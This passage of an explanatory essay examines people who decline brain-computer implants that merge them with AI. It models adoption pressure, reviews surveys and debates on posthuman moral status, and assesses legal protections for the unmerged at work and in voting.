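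Rainey also reports an experiment that is more hopeful for a slow partner. His laboratory mixed two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and the other red, in 60 small wells. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours the researchers let half of the communities found new ones and discarded the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities that were closest to yellow, which takes equal amounts of red and green, the red strain survived. Red didn't have to outgrow green, because the researchers were selecting for a colour that green couldn't produce alone. The equivalent for merged people would be a rule that let companies and governments continue only if people really made the decisions, however long that took.

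## What happens to people who do not merge

A society in which some people had merged with AI would still contain many who had not. Every child would start out unmerged, and some adults would refuse to merge. Others would be unable to afford an implant, or would have a condition that made brain surgery too dangerous. A device might also be unable to read someone's brain signals, as happened with two of the paralysed people who tried the UCLA copilot. Erler and Müller note that people differ in "BCI literacy", their ability to use a brain-computer interface, and that training may not help if the cause is the brain activity itself.

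People who do not merge matter to two premises of the argument. The second premise, that many people will connect their brains to AI, is false if most people keep refusing. The fourth, that posthumans will hold most of the power, is doubtful if the unmerged keep their jobs, votes and rights.

### How free choices add up to pressure

Suppose an implant gives its user a benefit worth 2 and has drawbacks totaling 5, counting the price, the operation and the risk. The user ends up at 2 − 5 = −3, whatever everyone else does. People without implants lose jobs and customers to people who have them, and their loss is 10 times the fraction of their competitors with implants. They end up at 0 if none of their competitors has an implant and at −10 if all of them do.

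| Share of competitors with an implant | Result with an implant | Result without one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 0 | Refuse |
| 10% | −3 | −1 | Refuse |
| 30% | −3 | −3 | No difference |
| 50% | −3 | −5 | Adopt |
| 100% | −3 | −10 | Adopt |

Once more than 30% of people have the implant, getting one is the better choice. Each new user then makes refusing worse for those still without one, until everyone has an implant and each person is 3 worse off than if nobody had. Nobody is forced, and each late adopter makes the best choice available. Anyone who then had the implant removed would drop to −10, even if the surgeon refunded the 5.

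Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) use a definition of "enhancement" that covers any change in someone's biology or psychology that tends to promote their well-being in given social and natural circumstances. An implant counts as an enhancement under this definition when 80% of competitors have one, because getting it improves a person's position from −8 to −3. Yet everyone would have been better off if the implants had never existed.

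In the model, anyone who adopts while the share is below 30% loses by it, so no one has a reason to go first. But real people differ, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences between people can decide whether a crowd breaks one window or starts a riot. Suppose 20% of workers want an implant whatever anyone else does. Another 15% mind surgery less than most, so their cost is 3.5 and they gain by adopting once the share passes 15%. The first group's choice leads the second to adopt, which raises the share to 35% and makes adopting the better choice for the remaining 65% too.

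The pressure on a person to get an implant depends on how many of their competitors have one, and that share may be very different from the share of the population. If 2% of a country had implants but 40% of its currency traders did, the other traders would be under pressure to get them, unlike the country's bakers. In some occupations, the pressure might start without competition. Erler and Müller single out the armed forces, where superiors expect people to obey orders.

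Pressure to merge may begin with devices outside the skull. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026), in *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, discuss portable equipment that monitors brain activity or stimulates the brain with weak currents or magnetic fields. They expect employers to encourage its use, openly or covertly, and perhaps to require it for some jobs. They think workers may feel compelled to enhance themselves even without pressure from an employer, in order to compete with enhanced colleagues, robots or AI. They report that people already stimulate their own brains at home and swap advice on Reddit.

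### What would break the model

In general, getting an implant is worthwhile once the share of competitors who have one exceeds (cost − benefit) ÷ loss, where the loss is what an unmerged person would suffer if every competitor had one. With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 30%. Different numbers can completely change the conclusion.

If the benefit were 6 instead of 2, adopting would be worthwhile from the start, and universal adoption would leave each person 1 better off. Much depends on whether an implant helps people produce more or only helps them beat one another. A merged chemist might discover a drug that unmerged patients can use, but a merged applicant who gets a job by answering faster has mostly taken it from somebody else.

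If the cost is lower, adoption spreads sooner but does less harm. At a cost of 3, the threshold falls to 10% and universal adoption leaves each person only 1 worse off. At a cost of 2, nobody loses by adopting. This is one reason to take non-surgical devices seriously, if they ever work well enough. But the cost includes dependence on the manufacturer and the risk of hacking, which may not fall with the price.

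AI could also make the advantage of merging worthless. Employers might use AI on its own if the human brain became a bottleneck, and merged applicants would then stop taking jobs from unmerged ones. With a loss of 3 instead of 10, adopting would never beat refusing, even if every competitor had an implant. People who had already paid for surgery would have paid for an advantage that no longer existed. Unmerged people would be better off relative to merged people than before, but still out of work.

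Erler and Müller seem to conclude the opposite, that the growing risk of people becoming obsolete will strengthen the case for merging. Both effects are possible at different times. People have a reason to connect to AI when it is slightly better than they are at a job, but they lose that reason once it no longer needs their help.

The model also fails if only a tiny elite merges, as Torres expects, because it describes competition among people in similar positions and leaves out ownership. If one competitor in a thousand had an implant, an unmerged person would lose just 0.01 in the model, even if the person with the implant owned the company. An elite could therefore dominate everyone else without putting anyone under pressure to join it.

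### What people say they want

Most people who answer surveys don't want a brain implant. For the largest American survey on the question, *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults in 2021 whether they would want a computer chip implant that let them process information more quickly and accurately. Only 20% said yes, and 78% said no. Asked about widespread use, 56% thought it would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good.

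*Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) gave a very different impression of the same survey in its headline, and reported that six in ten Americans would consider an implant if they could turn it off. But 59% had told Pew that an off switch would make widespread use more acceptable to them, and people can find that more acceptable without wanting an implant themselves.

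YouGov (2024) asked between 500 and 2,002 people in each of 17 markets whether they would consider getting a chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the commercial stage. Overall, 20% said they would consider it. The share was 11% in both the United States and Britain, and 38% in India, where the sample was urban. The American figure is well below Pew's, even though considering an implant takes less commitment than wanting one. This is probably because Pew named a benefit and YouGov did not, but the surveys were also more than two years apart, with a lot of news about Neuralink in between.

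*Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer, 2026) reports two laboratory studies with 203 and 197 participants. People were much more willing to use "active" methods, such as memory training, than "passive" ones, such as drugs, gene editing and implanted brain interfaces. Interest in science fiction weakly predicted willingness in both studies. Intelligence did not predict it consistently, which gives little support to the fear that the most intelligent people would rush to enhance themselves and leave the rest further behind.

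The newest figures are more favorable, but they don't concern implants. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In it, 39% were interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. The firm expects such devices to become a consumer market, so it is not neutral. Still, the numbers are plausible, since non-invasive devices don't require surgery.

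These surveys are evidence against the second premise if it means that many people are keen to merge, but they are weaker evidence about what people would do once others had merged. In Pew's survey, 78% of respondents would refuse an implant for themselves, but 60% thought that most people would feel pressure to get one if implants became widespread. This roughly matches the model, in which many people merge even though nearly everybody would rather not.

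Comparing Pew's 20% with the model's 30% cannot show that adoption would stall, because the 30% comes from invented numbers. A better survey would ask people whether they would have an implant if a tenth of their colleagues had one, then a third, then nearly all of them. Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, used a similar design for a medical question, asking people with spinal cord injuries or strokes whether they would accept surgery for varying degrees of recovery. Until someone runs such a survey about competition at work, Phoenix's prediction that holdouts will eventually give in remains a guess, though the model shows that it could come true even if people's wishes never changed.

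### Would posthumans count for more?

People who do not merge with AI might lose some of their moral protection, as well as the competition for jobs. Most people think it is permissible to kill a mouse to test a medicine but not to kill a person for the same purpose, because a person has a higher *moral status*. If posthumans' moral status were as far above ours as ours is above that of mice, they might be entitled to treat us in ways that would be wrong among equals.

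The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhanced people would not have higher moral status. On his view, full status comes from the capacity to act on reasons and be accountable to others for doing so, and everyone above a certain threshold has it equally. A brilliant judge has more of this capacity than a slow-witted thief, but she does not have a stronger right not to be killed. If such differences don't matter between humans above the threshold, a larger difference of the same kind shouldn't matter either.

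Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, thinks there could be another threshold of moral status above ours. A stone has no moral status, a mouse has some, and a person has more, so it would be surprising if the series stopped at our level. Buchanan could ask what capacity would put someone over the next threshold. Agar answers that we shouldn't expect to know, just as a mouse can't understand what entitles people to special treatment.

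This answer protects Agar's claim from refutation but also removes most of the evidence for it. A capacity that nobody can describe could be used to support almost any ranking. But Agar's claim only needs to be possible, because his argument is about risk. Beings with higher status might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people to save themselves, as we sacrifice laboratory animals. Ordinary people would face a new danger, and nobody has a claim to be raised to the higher status in compensation. Agar concludes that creating such beings would be wrong. He objects that they might have a legitimate claim to our sacrifice, which is worse for us than a mere excuse, but he does not say that they would deserve to rule.

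Jeff McMahan finds this possibility hard to dismiss because most of us already explain animals' lower status by their lesser mental capacities. If we do, we need a reason why a being with greater capacities than ours would not have higher status than we do. Buchanan proposes a threshold above which greater capacities do not raise status, but McMahan asks for a reason, other than our own convenience, why the threshold falls where it does.

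Thomas Douglas accepted in 2013 that Buchanan's reply fails and offered another. Suppose posthumans had higher status and ordinary people became less protected against morally permissible harm. Posthumans would be correspondingly better protected, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. This may be right for the population as a whole, but it offers little to unmerged people, who would lose protection.

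The dispute is less threatening for implants than for newly created beings. A merged person was an ordinary person before the operation, and may have gained only access to an AI. It would be strange if her life became more valuable than her brother's when she turned the device on, and stranger if it lost that extra value when the battery ran out or her subscription lapsed. Agar could reply that status depends on lasting capacities, which is why a sleeping person has the same status as one who is awake, but this works only if the AI's abilities have become her own.

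Buchanan also saw a practical danger that doesn't depend on who is right about moral status. Societies tie some rights to competence. Children can't sign contracts, and courts appoint guardians for adults with severe dementia, although both groups have full moral status. If merged people set the pace of business and government, they might judge everyone else incompetent by the new standard and restrict those people's rights to protect them. Merged people could also be wrong about their own moral status and act on the mistake. In a 2016 Pew survey, 63% of Americans thought people who received enhancements would feel superior to those who had not (reported by UPI, 2016).

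### Slavery, slaughter and the tallest ninety per cent

In a 2002 article on protecting "the endangered human", the law and bioethics scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned that posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people, foreseeing this, might try to kill the posthumans first. Either side's fear of the other could start the violence, even if no one were especially wicked. The three called for an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and genetic changes that children would inherit.

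Inherited changes could produce a separate population over time, but implants would not, because a merged mother would have an unmerged baby. Many families would include both kinds of people, which would make it harder for two hostile camps to form. Wealth can be inherited, though, so if only rich families could afford the devices for generations, the effect might be similar.

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* is a reply to Annas and his co-authors. Bostrom expects modified and unmodified people to overlap along a continuous range rather than form two distinct groups. He also points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already join forces and enslave the shortest 10%. They don't, which suggests that a well-organised society can survive even if it contains many possible alliances strong enough to destroy everyone else.

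The example shows that superior strength doesn't automatically lead to oppression. But tall people have little in common apart from their height, which doesn't help them conspire. Merged people might share a network, a supplier and an interest in laws that favoured their devices. They would also be better than other people at planning, which an alliance needs.

The more general reply is that rights have never depended on equal talent. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. Yet Jefferson owned several hundred slaves during his life, which shows that people who benefit from inequality can endorse this principle without acting on it. People who do not merge would therefore need courts and votes to protect their rights, as well as a sound argument.

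### People whom an implant brings back in

Some people, such as Noland Arbaugh, were already marginalised, and an implant has made them less so. The man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years could keep a full-time job, which he could hardly have done without a way to speak or type. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, expects brain-computer interfaces to help people with motor or speech impairments return to work.

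Public support for brain implants depends heavily on their purpose. In Pew's survey, 77% favoured implants that would let paralysed people move more and 8% opposed them, while only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought. So people can oppose merging without opposing brain-computer interfaces, and a ban on all such interfaces would take away some disabled people's only means of taking part in public life.

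Even so, a successful treatment can make life harder for people who decline it. Deaf people have some experience of this. When American regulators approved cochlear implants for children in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf objected strongly, partly because many of its members saw themselves as a community with its own language, not as patients, though it later became more accepting. In several rich countries most children born deaf now receive implants, and signers worry about having fewer schools and fewer people to sign with. Implants may greatly benefit the children who get them but leave those who don't with less company, even if no one has taken away their rights.

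Wide access to merging could also spread power. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a "compensation" hypothesis, in which people with weaker cognitive abilities would gain most from enhancement, and differences in ability would shrink and matter less. The rival "rich-get-richer" hypothesis predicts the reverse. Research on ordinary AI offers some support for the compensation hypothesis. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 15% on average, with far larger gains for novices than for experienced staff.

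If an implant had a similar effect, someone who had done badly at school could argue with officials and employers on better terms. But the support workers got their help through a screen, so the hope of spreading power is a reason to give everyone good AI. It is a reason to merge only if a brain connection adds something that a screen can't. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans expected widespread brain chips to widen the gap between higher and lower incomes, and 10% expected them to narrow it.

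### What existing rules protect

The broadest international statement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It opposes both explicit coercion to use neurotechnology, such as an employer's order, and implicit coercion, such as peer pressure. Under the Recommendation, use at work should be strictly voluntary. Workers should opt in individually, be free to opt out at any time, and have a say in whether to introduce the technology. The Recommendation also holds that laws on enhancement should not worsen inequality or lead to discrimination, and that healthy children should not receive neurotechnology to improve their performance.

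The Recommendation covers much of what an unmerged person would want, but UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. According to Inside Privacy, it is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments. A worker still can't sue under it if their employer ignores it.

Chile has gone further in binding law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and information from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. The case shows that a court will enforce the protection, but it concerned the privacy of someone who had used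 a device. Nobody has yet asked the court what Chile owes people who refuse to use one.

American law has the same emphasis. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf, writing in August 2026, count four states that have added neural data to their consumer privacy laws. Connecticut's addition took effect in July 2026. These laws restrict what companies may do with brain recordings, but Colorado's and Connecticut's don't cover people as employees. A proposed federal law would address workplace discrimination, but Congress has not passed it. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf say that coerced enhancement has received much less attention than brain data, and that some stimulation devices may escape FDA regulation altogether.

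The most direct protection for people who do not merge comes from older laws written for another purpose. Pew notes that some American states ban employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants. Wisconsin's law, which dates from 2006, when the worry was about identification tags under the skin, bars anyone from requiring another person to have a microchip implanted. Its wording seems broad enough to include a chip in the brain.

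### Working and voting without an implant

All of these rules deal with someone who gives an order or takes data, but the pressure in the adoption model involves neither. If a firm interviews two accountants and hires the one whose implant lets her finish the test in half the time, it hasn't required the other to get one. Wisconsin's law would not help the rejected accountant, and neither would a rule that use at work must be voluntary, because she never got the job. UNESCO's wording on discrimination comes closest to covering her, but a government would have to decide whether preferring faster work counts as discrimination against people who work at an ordinary human speed.

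Disability law is an obvious model for protecting people who do not merge, since it already requires employers to make adjustments for people who can't do a task in the usual way. In the United States, an impairment counts as a disability if it substantially limits someone compared with most people in the general population. If most people had implants, an unmerged person might well be substantially limited by that comparison. But she would still have to show that she had an impairment, and a healthy brain does not count as an impairment.

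A law could instead forbid employers to ask about implants or to set speed requirements that only merged people can meet, unless the job requires it. Such an exception would be easy to justify for emergency surgery but not for bookkeeping. The law would also have to allow for workers like Arbaugh, who need their implants to do the job at all. It would raise costs, and companies in countries without such a law would undercut those that obeyed it. Erler and Müller give another reason to doubt that lawmakers would go this far. They suggest that making staff wear a non-invasive device might be no worse than making them attend training, unless it violates their privacy or their freedom from interference with their minds.

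The Swiss canton of Geneva has something closer to a right to stay out. In 2023 its voters amended the cantonal constitution to add a right to "digital integrity", including a right to a life offline. It was written with websites and apps in mind, but the principle would carry over to implants, since a person who needs an implant to deal with the tax office is in much the same position as one who needs a smartphone.

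The right to vote is better protected than the right to work. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds most of the world's states, guarantees citizens equal suffrage without unreasonable restrictions, and no election law gives people extra votes for thinking faster. The danger that Buchanan describes would come through tests of competence. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, until Congress suspended the tests in 1965 and later banned them nationwide. A test of whether voters could follow legislation written by merged people could exclude the unmerged in the same way, and its defenders could say that it treated everybody alike.

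Influence between elections has no such protection. If merged lobbyists could read a 2,000-page bill and propose amendments within an hour, an unmerged citizens' group that needed three weeks would finish after the vote. Parliaments could set a minimum time for debate and require a version of each bill that an unmerged reader can follow. That would slow merged legislators down, and governments competing with faster ones abroad would be tempted to waive the delay. But a parliament, unlike a company, doesn't risk bankruptcy by working slowly, so it has more freedom to work at the speed of its slowest members.
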